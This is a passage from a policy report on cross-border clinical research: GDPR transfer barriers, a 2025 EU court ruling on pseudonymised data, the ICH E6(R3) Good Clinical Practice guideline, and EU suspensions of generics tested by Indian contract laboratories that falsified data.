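The cost comparison in the first section does not apply here, because the NIH could not have complied without a change in American law, however much it spent. Private universities and companies could sign the clauses. The academies complain that this gave private firms an advantage over public researchers, even when public money had paid for the data. The outcome for the NIH resembled withdrawal, except that what disappeared was European data. The academies warn that if international studies go ahead without Europeans,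 nobody will know whether the results apply to them.

### Is the law the obstacle?

Some researchers attribute difficulties in sharing health data to how the GDPR is interpreted. *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* concludes that the regulation does not itself prohibit sharing data for science, and that problems arise because countries, and institutions within them, interpret it differently. *Bridging evidence worlds* makes the same point about studies that use routine health records from several European countries.

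There is good evidence of confusion about the GDPR, including the split among regulators over foreign sponsors. José Florez, a Harvard professor of medicine, told the NIH's advisers that lawyers at American institutions working on the same project could not agree on what the GDPR required. Peloquin and Machin, two lawyers at Ropes & Gray, found that organisations kept confusing a patient's consent to take part in a trial, given under the rules of Good Clinical Practice, with consent to the use of personal data under the GDPR. A sponsor may use the data on a legal basis other than consent.

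Interpretation of the GDPR explains delays within Europe well, because data moving between EEA countries need no special legal ground for transfer. It explains delays involving the NIH less convincingly, because Article 46, which governs the safeguards for transfers outside the EEA, requires that people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. A generous reading of the article cannot give a Norwegian patient the right to sue a US agency.

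The academies' proposals fall between the two positions. They argue that the Commission could solve the problem by rewording its standard clauses so that all the partners can sign. They also complain that regulators gave so little guidance on tailor-made contracts that national authorities would not set up a process for approving them. Officials could fix both problems without amending the GDPR or passing other legislation. But new clauses would still have to provide a remedy that the Court of Justice accepts, so Bentzen and colleagues also want the United States to give foreign research participants legal rights.

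In an interview for *Factors that influence data sharing through data sharing platforms*, a researcher described trying to renew an expired agreement with an Australian group. One institute's lawyers insisted on the EU clauses, and the other's said they could not sign them. As in some other cases, it is hard to tell whether the clauses really conflicted with Australian law or either side was being too cautious.

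### Contracts and the handling of data

The stalled transfers are a change in practice, since records that would have gone to Maryland stayed in Copenhagen. But they concern public research, so they are weak evidence about CROs, most of which are private firms that can sign the clauses. A CRO's new contract shows what it has promised, but to learn whether it kept the promise, an auditor or inspector would have to check who opened the patients' records, whether staff copied them elsewhere, and whether the CRO deleted them at the end.

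Codes of conduct give somewhat better evidence of what firms do, because the GDPR requires an independent body to monitor the private firms that join one. In 2024 the French authority CNIL approved a code for contract research organizations (CROs) that their European federation had drafted. The monitors check work covered by the GDPR, so their checks would not show whether a CRO in Hyderabad handles American patients' records the same way.

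Enforcement can reveal that a company's practices don't match its documents. In 2024, CNIL fined Cegedim Santé, a French vendor of software for doctors, €800,000. The company had treated the patient data it supplied for health studies as anonymous, but CNIL found that the data were only pseudonymised and that the company lacked the required authorisation.

Similar handling of European and American records would not prove that the GDPR had spread. Pseudonymisation is standard procedure in most scientific studies, according to the academies, so a CRO that codes the records of patients in Ohio may be following common research practice. Deletion dates and limits on reuse would be better signs of European influence. A useful study would compare how CROs with and without European clients handled the records of patients outside Europe before and after 2018.

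### When coded data stop being personal

A dispute over a failed bank has since changed the law on coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of them in coded form to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, and the case, *EDPS v SRB*, reached the Court of Justice.

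The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. The Court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) explains that coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board still had a duty to tell people where their comments would go when it collected them, regardless of what the recipient, Deloitte, could work out from them. The ruling interprets the data protection law for EU institutions, which is very closely modelled on the GDPR, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

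In *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials*, the law firm Cuatrecasas infers that a CRO may fall outside the GDPR if it cannot realistically identify the patients. The CRO must have no access to the key, and the data must not contain details that would identify someone. The second condition is hard to meet in a small study of a rare disease. Cuatrecasas advises sponsors to state in the contract that the CRO cannot obtain the key and must not try to identify anyone. The sponsor remains a controller and must still inform the patients.

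This would help the statistician in Hyderabad more than a CRO whose staff visit hospitals to check the database against patients' charts, because those staff see names. It is less clear whether it helps foreign sponsors. In many trials the hospital keeps the key, so a sponsor could argue that it is in Deloitte's position. But Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the concept of pseudonymised data* cautions that the judgment does not settle the status of key-coded clinical data.

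According to Ropes & Gray's *It's all relative*, the ruling matters most for sending coded research data to American sponsors and academic centres, and for receiving coded data to train AI models. But none of the Court's main findings concerns transfers out of the EU. A hospital that holds the key is still handling personal data when it sends the coded records, and a cautious hospital lawyer can still insist on following the transfer rules. Genetic studies probably benefit least from the ruling, because a genome can identify someone without a key.

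### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. The proposal would also have let the Commission set technical criteria for when coded data stop being personal. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board objected that such criteria would determine the GDPR's scope, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

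The member states rejected the new definition. A June 2026 draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds a separate article on pseudonymisation. After a public consultation, the Board would issue an opinion on when coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people. Controllers would still have to show that their own coding does this, and a sponsor could not assume that its CRO was outside the law.

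The same draft would make some research easier. Research could serve commercial purposes and still count as scientific, and reusing data for research would count as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected. The draft would also make an allowance for health data that end up in an AI developer's training set by accident, if the developer had tried to keep them out. The allowance would not cover data that users give to a finished model, such as the doctors' notes that the CRO sends to its model provider.

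The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it keeps the existing definition of personal data, and negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Members of Parliament had by then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, by the count in noyb's *Ranking*. (noyb is a campaign group chaired by Max Schrems, who brought the case against the Privacy Shield, and it considers the package a gift to large technology companies.)

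The Commission proposed no changes to the GDPR's chapter on transfers. The June draft alters it only slightly, mainly so that tax authorities can exchange data with other countries. Even if Parliament accepted that draft in full, the NIH still could not sign the standard clauses.

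## Good Clinical Practice as a shared international standard

The US National Institutes of Health could not sign the EU's data clauses because US and EU laws, written separately, conflicted. Drug regulators have avoided many such conflicts by writing technical requirements together, including the international guideline on Good Clinical Practice (GCP). A sponsor that follows the guideline can submit the same trial in the United States, the EU and Japan, although each regulator still decides whether the evidence justifies approving the drug.

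### How ICH began

Before 1990, drug companies often repeated work for each market. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes stability studies, which show how long a drug keeps, as the most urgent case. Companies ran several sets of these studies because regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan had different requirements.

The European Community began harmonising its members' drug rules in the 1980s, as it moved towards a single market. Plans to harmonise rules with the United States and Japan took shape in 1989 at a World Health Organization (WHO) conference of drug regulators in Paris, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from the three regions met in Brussels and founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which became the International Council for Harmonisation in 2015.

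Three of ICH's six founding members were regulators and three were industry associations. They produced nearly 30 guidelines in the first decade. ICH's steering committee approved the GCP guideline, E6, on 1 May 1996 and recommended that the three regions' regulators adopt it. The guideline sets out the duties of sponsors, ethics committees and investigators, the doctors who run a trial at each hospital.

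No single region wrote E6, so its spread is not quite a Brussels Effect. Market size still mattered, since the founders were the leading regions for new drugs. Contracts usually required a Brazilian hospital in a trial for those markets to follow E6, years before Brazil's regulator had a vote on it.

### From draft to law

Any ICH member or observer can propose a guideline. If the Assembly of all members and observers accepts the topic, a working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts the text, which then passes through five steps. The table gives the dates for E6(R3), the third revision of the GCP guideline, as listed in EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Annex 1 covers clinical trials in general. Annex 2 adds guidance for trials that collect data in patients' homes, fit into ordinary medical care or reuse existing health records.

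| Step | What happens | Principles and Annex 1 | Annex 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts agree on a technical document | | |
| 2 | All members, including industry, accept it; regulators then adopt it as a draft | 19 May 2023 | 6 November 2024 |
| 3 | Regulators consult the public and the experts revise the draft | EU: 26 May to 26 September 2023 | EU: 29 November 2024 to 28 February 2025 |
| 4 | Regulators adopt the final text | 6 January 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
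| 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect | EU: 23 July 2025 | EU: 15 January 2027 |

ICH cannot fine anyone, and almost every duty in E6 is worded as "should". The guideline gets its force from the laws of each jurisdiction, which take different forms. Twomey (2025), in *Overview of ICH E6 R3 renovation*, notes that EU law requires trials in a marketing application to comply with GCP. (Twomey is EMA's head of inspections and chaired the ICH group that wrote the Principles and Annex 1.) The UK government's *Clinical trials for medicines* explains that the United Kingdom enforces the GCP principles through its clinical trial regulations. Japan has a ministerial ordinance on GCP.

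In the United States, the FDA publishes E6 as guidance, which does not bind companies. Its regulations contain the binding duties, including the GCP condition for foreign trials the FDA did not authorise in advance. A sponsor can therefore depart from E6 without breaking the law, but it must be ready to persuade a reviewer that the results are still reliable.

### Who belongs

In 2015 ICH became an association under Swiss law and opened its membership to other regulators and industry groups. It had 8 members and 2 observers that year, and 18 members and 33 observers by June 2021. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. China's regulator joined in 2017 and won a seat on the management committee in 2018. Nigeria and South Africa became members in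 November 2025, according to Swissmedic.

A regulator that wants to join ICH must normally have implemented three guidelines already: E6, one on stability studies and one on manufacturing active ingredients. In return for a vote, it must implement five more within five years, mostly on reporting side effects and on the format of applications. Siegmann and Anderljung listed promotion through international bodies as one way EU rules enter foreign law, and ICH shows how such a body can make adoption a condition of membership. The condition applies only to regulators, so a hospital or CRO can work to E6 in a country that has never joined.

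### What the sponsor can delegate

The Boston sponsor in the earlier example may hand its data management and statistics to the CRO in Hyderabad, but under E6(R3) it keeps the ultimate responsibility for patients' safety and the reliability of the data. It should check beforehand that the CRO can do the work, and should be able to see the CRO's procedures and performance figures. A written agreement lists the tasks the CRO takes over, and any task not listed stays with the sponsor. The CRO should manage the quality of its own work and report any incident that might affect patients or results.

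American regulations, by contrast, let a sponsor transfer legal obligations to a CRO in writing, and the FDA can then take action against the CRO for failing to meet them. A sponsor that also wants to sell in Europe gains little from this, because European regulators will still hold it responsible for the same work.

The sponsor should also oversee important work that the CRO subcontracts. In the example, this includes work by the software vendor that stores the patients' results, and probably by the model provider if the model's drafts end up in safety reports. The sponsor may have no contract with either company, in which case it has to rely on whatever rights the CRO negotiated.

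Hospitals and, where applicable, service providers should also agree in their contracts to inspections by domestic and foreign regulators, with direct access to their facilities and to source records, such as a patient's original hospital chart. The CRO in Hyderabad has therefore promised its client that it will allow FDA inspections. If it refuses one, it breaches its contract and may leave the sponsor with data that the FDA won't accept.

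An inspector who arrives two years after the trial needs a record of what people did to the data. Suppose a nurse in Kraków enters a blood pressure of 150 and later changes it to 130. The software should keep both values, the time of the change, the user's name and, where appropriate, the reason. This history is called the audit trail, and nobody should switch it off. The sponsor also should not have exclusive control of the database, because the sponsor could then change 150 to 130 without detection.

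Audit trails are a likely case of de facto spillover, like Vendor 1's database in the first section. Reviewing them is different because it takes staff time in every trial. E6(R3) makes review a planned activity whose extent depends on risk, but a CRO could easily leave it out of a study that no foreign regulator will inspect, even if the study uses the same software.

### What changed with E6(R3)

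In 2016, ICH inserted an addendum into the 1996 text to create the second revision, E6(R2). It already expected sponsors to oversee subcontractors and to validate their software, which means testing and documenting that the software does what the trial needs. E6(R3) is a complete rewrite. *ICH E6(R2) to ICH E6(R3) Comparison* (2025), from ACRP, a professional association for people who run trials, associates E6(R2) with oversight of work delegated to CROs. E6(R3) refers to service providers in general, so it more clearly covers firms that don't call themselves CROs, such as couriers, home-nursing agencies and makers of wearable sensors. Annex 2 will make these firms more common in trials, since it explains how a sponsor can ship drugs to patients' homes and collect measurements there.

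One new provision makes such suppliers easier to use by letting a service provider rely on quality procedures that it did not design for GCP, as long as they are fit for purpose in the trial. A hosting company with thousands of customers therefore doesn't have to build a special system for the few that run trials. This probably weakens spillover, because the supplier can keep working as before while the sponsor has to show that the supplier's procedures are good enough.

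E6(R3) also has a new section on data governance, which applies to investigators as well as sponsors. It covers data from first entry to destruction, including corrections, transfers between systems, and the steps for finalising a dataset before analysis. A correction should be traceable to the person or computer system that made it. The section also covers who can see which patients received the drug and which received a placebo. A badly configured user account can reveal this information.

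Good Clinical Practice's rules on computerised systems cover security, backups, access rights and what to do when a system fails. The sponsor or investigator responsible for a system should ensure it has been validated for the trial, even if another firm developed it, and should keep the documents that prove this. They should also validate later changes, in proportion to the risk. That is harder with software, including AI models, that a vendor updates on its own schedule. Sponsors should also assess a hospital's electronic records before choosing it as a trial site, so a hospital with a poor audit trail can miss out on the trial.

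### Different dates in different countries

Sidley's *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) dates the American version to September 2025. The EU had put the same text into effect two months earlier, and other countries took longer.

| Jurisdiction | Legal form of GCP | Status of E6(R3) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal requirement for trials in marketing applications | Principles and Annex 1 in effect since 23 July 2025; Annex 2 from 15 January 2027 |
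| United States | FDA guidance alongside binding regulations | Published in September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Clinical trial regulations | Amended regulations in full effect since 28 April 2026 |
| Japan | Ministerial ordinance | Revision planned for summer 2026, after a delay |

Japan's health ministry postponed the revision of its GCP ordinance to summer, according to Pharma Japan's *MHLW Pushes Back GCP Ordinance Revision to Summer* (2026). The ministry had still not revised it by 12 June, when Pharma Japan published *MHLW Official Urges Proper IRB Selection under New GCP Rules* (2026). By then the EU had applied the new GCP text for more than ten months.

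The local rules that Japan had kept on top of the shared ones matter more than the delay. *Clinical Trial Ecosystem Project*, from Japan's drug agency, PMDA, sets out plans to reduce Japan-specific GCP regulations and have a single ethics committee review each trial. The agency also wants committees to accept meeting papers in English, and companies and hospitals to drop procedures that go beyond what other regions do. Japan helped found ICH and had shared the GCP guideline for nearly three decades, yet part of the extra work came from habit, which a new ordinance can't remove.

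China's drug regulator and health commission revised the country's own GCP rule in 2020, three years before ICH published the draft of E6(R3). As an ICH member, China must implement the new version. ICH listed India's regulator as an observer in 2021, and observers have no such obligation. India's 2019 rules on clinical trials require compliance with the country's own GCP guidelines. The CRO in Hyderabad may therefore follow E6(R3) for the sponsor in Boston because its contract requires this, and follow the Indian guidelines for a trial with only Indian patients. If it trains all its staff in one set of procedures for convenience, that is spillover that does not result from ICH membership.

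Even if the same text were in force everywhere, countries could apply it differently. E6(R3) lets sponsors depart from the details in its annexes if they can justify another approach that achieves the purpose. Inspectors in Warsaw and Tokyo could apply the same sentence and disagree about whether a sponsor's justification was good enough.

### Evidence on practice

The main evidence on whether regulators follow ICH guidelines comes from surveys by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS). ICH's founding industry members ran the first, a pilot in 2017 that asked drug companies for their views. ICH hired CIRS for the next survey, in early 2019, which compared companies' answers with regulators' answers. A follow-up came in 2020 and 2021. About 30 companies took part each time.

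CIRS distinguished between implementation, adequate implementation and adherence. A regulator had implemented a guideline if it had declared that it had adopted it, usually by publishing it. Implementation was adequate if the regulator had made no changes, or only justified ones that did not add to the regulatory burden. A regulator that published E6 but demanded an extra signature on every page, for example, would have implemented it, but not adequately. Adherence meant that the regulator consistently applied the guideline in practice.

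ICH reported that companies and regulators mostly agreed, and that implementation improved from one survey to the next. Both groups had reasons to give favourable answers. The last survey helped to decide which regulators could stand for election to ICH's management committee, and companies may not want to criticise an agency that decides on their products, even through an intermediary. The question about adherence also covers only regulators, so it can show that Brazil's agency applies E6 when it reviews an application, but not that a hospital in São Paulo keeps its audit trail switched on.

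Inspections give a closer view of daily practice because inspectors compare databases with hospital charts and question staff. Regulators tend to choose sites where they expect problems or where one site's results matter a lot, so the share of inspections that find faults is a poor estimate of how common faults are across all sites. Still, a single inspection can reveal that a firm with good documents has fabricated its results, as happened at several Indian laboratories whose studies supported medicines on sale in Europe.

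Sponsors' own audits of CROs and vendors would be a richer source, but most are private. E6(R3) advises regulators to request audit reports only in certain cases, such as when they suspect serious violations. This is sensible because auditors will write more frankly if they don't expect a regulator to read the report. But it also means that the people who know most about whether suppliers follow GCP seldom publish their findings.

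It is even harder to measure how ICH membership affects approval times, trial quality or where trials take place. Researchers cannot simply compare a country before and after it joined, because a regulator must normally implement E6 before it can join. Any improvement from GCP may therefore come before membership, while the effects of other guidelines will arrive over the following five years or more.

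China shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of joining ICH. Its regulator was already clearing a large backlog of applications when it joined in 2017, and in 2018 it began to let trials start if it had raised no objection within 60 working days. Both changes would have sped up drug development in China even without ICH, and they probably also made the country more attractive to foreign sponsors. A better study would compare several countries that joined at different times with similar countries that did not join, and would record when each guideline took effect. To measure trial quality, it would also need inspectors who used the same methods in every country.

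ICH's supporters credit it with eliminating duplicate trials and bringing drugs to patients sooner. This is plausible for the three founding regions, where companies had been repeating studies. But the anniversary publication is mostly testimony from people who worked on the guidelines, and one contributor proposed a research fund so that academics could study how the guidelines had affected product development.

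### Industry, universities and poorer countries

Companies helped write the rules that regulators apply to them. EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, hosted ICH's founding meeting at its offices and says it has since provided leadership and expertise on topics including GCP. In 2012 ICH responded to concerns about its governance by giving regulators the final say on guidelines, and since the 2015 reform only regulators can vote to adopt one. Industry still has influence earlier in the process, because its experts sit in the working groups and all members, including industry, should agree on a text before regulators release it as a draft.

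Companies have not necessarily made GCP too lax. They want regulators to accept their data, and if one regulator rejected a weak standard, the duplicate studies that ICH exists to prevent would return. Large companies may tolerate demanding paperwork more easily than anyone else, because they can spread the cost of procedures and software over dozens of trials.

Universities often can't, and academics made this a central complaint about E6(R2). Twomey reports that they considered it disproportionate and "one-size-fits-all", and that critics sent an open letter to ICH and EMA. They also complained that people applied GCP to studies outside its scope. In response, E6(R3) added a principle that procedures should be proportionate to the risks to patients and the importance of the data. It also states more clearly that it covers trials that test medicines on people and whose results a sponsor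 intends to submit to regulators, though local rules can extend the principles to other trials of medicines. Twomey's summary is that data should be good enough to support a decision but need not be perfect.

It is unclear whether this will reduce the work. Sidley, a law firm, tells its clients that E6(R3) brings "heightened expectations" and requires significant investment in compliance systems and training. A sponsor may reasonably do more than the text requires. Suppose a lighter plan for checking hospital records saves €1 million, but losing the data would cost €100 million. The lighter plan is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1% chance that a regulator will reject the data. Sponsors will believe the risk is that low only after they see inspectors accept such plans, so EMA's training of inspectors in October 2024 and May 2025 may matter as much as the new wording. A university that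 compares two old drugs and seeks no approval has much less to lose, and should benefit sooner if its own ethics committee and lawyers accept the narrower scope.

The complaint that poorer countries have little say is harder to answer. For its first two decades, ICH mostly offered them information. It set up a group for outside regulators in 1999 and let regional bodies observe its working groups from 2004, but experts from outside regulators could not join the drafting until 2011. In May 2021, founding and standing members still supplied 441 of the 759 experts in working groups, and ordinary observers supplied 64. Observers can propose topics but cannot vote on guidelines, and a country must adopt a GCP standard that others wrote before it can get a vote.

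ICH has responded mainly by admitting more regulators and paying for training. Mike Ward, who used to represent Health Canada and the WHO at ICH, argued in the anniversary publication that newer members should take more responsibility in ICH's governing bodies. He also wanted relevant ICH guidelines to define the requirements for registering drugs in low- and middle-income countries, with continued support for those countries' regulators. Another contributor, Ana Carolina Moreira Marino Araujo of Brazil's drug agency, pointed out that local trade associations and academics do not participate directly in ICH, and advised new members to consult them on draft guidelines.

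The WHO may also offer poorer countries an alternative forum. It published GCP guidelines for comment in July 2026, according to GMP News' *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*. Poorer countries' position within ICH improved when Nigeria and South Africa joined in time to vote on Annex 2 in June 2026. However, the two countries joined ten months after regulators had adopted the Principles and Annex 1, which contain the duties on outsourcing, data and inspections that their hospitals will have to follow.

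## European suspensions of medicines tested by Indian contract laboratories

Between 2015 and 2024, the EU suspended hundreds of generic medicines because regulators no longer trusted the Indian contract research organisations (CROs) that had tested them. These cases show how much a regulator can do when it decides that the records of a CRO on another continent do not meet the standard of Good Clinical Practice.

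### One study behind many medicines

A generic medicine contains the same active substance as a brand-name one. Its maker does not have to repeat the trials that showed the original to be safe and effective if it can show that the generic delivers the substance to the body in the same way. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024) on the most recent case explains that a generic that delivers too much may cause more side effects, and one that delivers too little may work late or not at all.

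Companies test this with a bioequivalence study, usually on a few dozen healthy volunteers. Half take the generic first and the brand-name drug some days later, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Staff draw blood repeatedly after each dose, and a laboratory measures the drug's concentration in each sample. The measurements form a curve for each volunteer and drug, from which statisticians calculate the peak concentration and total exposure. Under the EU's standard criterion, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to brand must lie between 80% and 125% on both measures, so an interval from 78% to 102% fails.

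The result depends on honest handling of the samples. If someone relabelled a volunteer's brand-name samples as generic ones, the ratio would be close to 100% regardless of how the generic tablet performed.

One study can support many products. Developers often sell a finished application file to many companies, each of which then obtains its own authorisations in the countries where it sells. In one case in the EMA report, a study of 100 mg tablets of sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, supported the authorisations of 18 companies, more than half of them apparently parts of the Sandoz group. Reviewers also extended its results to the 25 mg and 50 mg tablets. Many companies that buy these files probably never deal with the CRO, so they can't easily check its work.

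### The route to a suspension

A case usually begins when inspectors from a national medicines agency visit a CRO or examine its records remotely. If the problem affects several countries, a member state or the European Commission can refer it to EMA under Article 31 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for human use. EMA's committee for human medicines (CHMP) asks the companies selling the medicines for other evidence of bioequivalence and then adopts an opinion.

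Companies that disagree have 15 days to request a re-examination, in which the committee can consider only data it had before its first opinion. The Commission then issues a decision that binds every member state. To have a suspension lifted, a company must demonstrate bioequivalence with reliable data, typically from a new study at another CRO. The study must compare the generic with a medicine authorised in the EU, so a study that used the brand-name tablet sold in another market does not count.

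The committee does not have to prove that a medicine is harmful, or that anyone falsified the particular study behind it. The law requires the seller to show bioequivalence, and the seller can't do this if its only evidence comes from a CRO that the committee does not trust. (All the cases below ran under the 2001 directive. A reform of EU pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), so later cases may follow a different procedure.)

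### GVK, Semler and Synchron

| CRO | Main finding | Review began | Commission decision | Medicines affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Manipulated heart recordings | September 2014 | 16 July 2015 | About 700 forms and strengths suspended, 300 kept |
| Semler Research Centre, Bangalore | Substituted and manipulated samples | April 2016 | 22 September 2016 | Between 136 and about 300 suspended, depending on the count |
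| Synchron Research Services, Ahmedabad | False data | January 2022 | 28 November 2022 | About 100 suspended, fewer than 30 kept |
| Synapse Labs, Pune | Signs of duplicated results, weak data controls | July 2023 | 24 May 2024 | Over 400 reviewed, about 35 kept |

French inspectors found that GVK staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's activity, over at least five years, according to the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*. AFP's *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015) reported irregularities in all nine trials the inspectors examined. ECGs help to protect volunteers but do not measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, and François Hébert, deputy head of the French agency, acknowledged that they were not the most essential data. But the committee reasoned that if many staff had falsified one kind of record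 for years, it could not trust the others.

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg suspended 25 generics before EMA's committee gave its opinion, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* (2015). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* records that the later decision was the largest EU-wide suspension of generics and that GVK denied the manipulation.

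The FDA and the WHO had already inspected Semler, and the committee relied on their findings. It gave its opinion in under three months, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Semler*. The substitution of samples at Semler was more directly relevant to bioequivalence than GVK's ECGs. Scrip's *Semler Dirty Data* reported close to 300 suspended products, while FDAnews' *EMA Suspends 136 Drugs Over Flawed Bioequivalence Studies* gave a lower figure, probably because they counted strengths or national versions differently. For the same reason, the totals in the table are a poor guide to which case was the largest.

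The FDA also acted first on Synchron, rejecting all the CRO's studies in September 2021 after concluding that it was "responsible for the creation of false data", according to the European Medicines Agency's *CHMP List of questions* (2022). The Cyprus Press and Information Office (2022) reported that inspectors from EU countries had found irregularities there earlier, but the EU-wide review began only four months after the FDA's decision.

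In May 2022 the committee found adequate data from other sources for about 20 authorised medicines and recommended suspending about 100, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synchron Research Service*. After a re-examination, eight more medicines avoided suspension because the committee identified an alternative study, according to the agency's *Synchron*.

### Synapse Labs

Spain's medicines agency inspected Synapse remotely in 2020 and 2022. The inspectors examined studies from 2009 to 2019 and reported five critical findings. Four concerned Synapse's computer systems and procedures, which did not adequately protect the data. The fifth was that pairs of volunteers had overlapping concentration curves in more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018. The inspectors considered this consistent with someone copying one volunteer's results to another. Synapse accepted most of the findings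 and could not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

Spain referred the case to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on 27 June 2023. The agency's committee reviewed over 400 medicines, some of them still awaiting approval. On 15 December 2023 it found enough other evidence for about 35 and recommended suspending the rest or refusing to authorise them, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023).

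Some companies had commissioned new studies elsewhere, including the sitagliptin study that 18 sellers relied on. Others showed they had never needed the Synapse study. Two sellers of nortriptyline, an antidepressant, kept their authorisations based on laboratory tests of how the tablets dissolve. The EU accepts these tests in place of a study on volunteers for some highly soluble, fully absorbed drugs.

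Other companies defended Synapse's data, pointing out that regulators from several EU countries, the UK and the United States had inspected the CRO and found it compliant, and that sponsors' own monitors had watched the studies. The committee replied that inspections and audits can miss serious violations. Some companies suggested that volunteers of the same race who were related to one another might process a drug similarly. The committee answered that this could not produce identical blood levels over time.

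The companies' better argument was that they had used software to search their own studies for duplicated curves and found problems in only two. This evidence concerned the studies themselves, and by rejecting it the committee may have discounted some properly conducted ones. But such software can't detect other kinds of manipulation, such as repeating a measurement until it gives a convenient value. The committee concluded that the failure of Synapse's quality system put all its studies in doubt, including those for which it had done only the clinical or only the laboratory part.

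Companies also argued that nobody had reported unusual side effects or loss of effect. EMA agreed there was no evidence of harm, but the committee doubted that routine safety monitoring would detect a failure of bioequivalence. This seems right for a small difference in dose, whose effects a doctor could easily mistake for a change in the patient's illness.

Eight companies or groups requested a re-examination. This restored one medicine, a version of the cancer drug sunitinib, because a technical problem had caused the committee to overlook its supporting evidence. The committee confirmed the other recommendations on 21 March 2024, and the Commission's binding decision followed on 24 May, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse*. That was three and a half years after the first Spanish inspection.

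### Acting on the customers

European regulators refused the evidence from these CROs and did not need to punish any of them directly. Companies that had relied on the evidence lost sales or paid for new studies. This power to accept or reject data leaves a CRO with little say. Synapse disputed the validity of the Spanish inspections, but the committee considered this outside its task and passed the objections to the Spanish agency, which stood by its findings. Only companies whose medicines were affected could ask for a re-examination.

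The loss is greater when regulators act on one another's findings. Soon after Europe acted against Synapse, the FDA did too. It wrote to the CRO in February 2024 about anomalies that indicated falsification and rejected all its data in June, according to the agency's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024). The FDA based its decision on its own analysis of data that companies had submitted, although Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* describes it as following EMA's lead, which fits the timing. In April 2025, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, cited EMA's findings when it told companies how to proceed with applications that used Synapse studies, in *Bioequivalence studies performed by Contract Research Organisation (Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd)* (2025).

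These regulators already required bioequivalence and reliable data, so they did not have to adopt a European rule. Instead, information about a contract research organisation (CRO) spread from one regulator to another. A shared standard makes this easier, because a sample swapped in Bangalore is as useless to the US regulator as to the European one.

The penalties still differed. The FDA let the affected generics stay on the market but changed their rating to "BX", meaning the data do not show them to be interchangeable with the brand-name drug. Doctors can still prescribe them, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute them automatically. Since generics depend heavily on substitution, a company can lose many of its sales while patients keep access to the medicine. Companies had 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies or withdraw the product, and about a year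 to submit new data. The earlier action against Synchron and another CRO had downgraded between 100 and 200 generic applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

Regulators can also reject only part of a CRO's work. The FDA (2025) concluded that Raptim Research, a CRO in Navi Mumbai, had falsified data from laboratory tests. It rejected those tests but decided to judge Raptim's studies on volunteers case by case. This is fairer to companies whose studies were sound, but the regulator has to do more work and be more confident that the misconduct was limited to the tests it rejected.

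### When patients need the medicine

Suspending a medicine is harder than rejecting the study behind it, because a suspension would affect every seller of the drug if they all relied on that study. The EU therefore lets each country decide whether a medicine is critical, based on the disease and the available alternatives. In both the Synapse and GVK cases, countries could postpone the suspension of a critical medicine for up to 24 months. In the Synapse case, the medicine's seller had to submit a new study within 12 months.

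During that time, patients take a medicine whose bioequivalence nobody has reliably shown. This can still be the right choice. For example, untreated epilepsy is usually more dangerous than a tablet that may deliver slightly too much or too little of a drug. The exception temporarily protects the seller's income but does little for the CRO, because the seller still has to pay a different CRO to repeat the work.

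The risk of shortages may nevertheless affect how regulators treat CROs. An agency that knows a suspension would cause a shortage has a reason to delay or narrow it, and shortages are more likely when the CRO has many clients. In the Raptim case, the FDA reviewed the supply of all the affected drugs and worked with other manufacturers to keep it adequate.

### What changed in India

The published decisions contain much more about what happened to the medicines than about what happened to the CROs. GVK stayed in contract research and has operated as Aragen Life Sciences since 2021. The FDA told Synapse that it would have to correct failures throughout its systems before the agency could rely on its data again. Synapse therefore has a reason to reform if it expects its clients to return, but the FDA's demand does not show that Synapse has changed how its staff handle samples.

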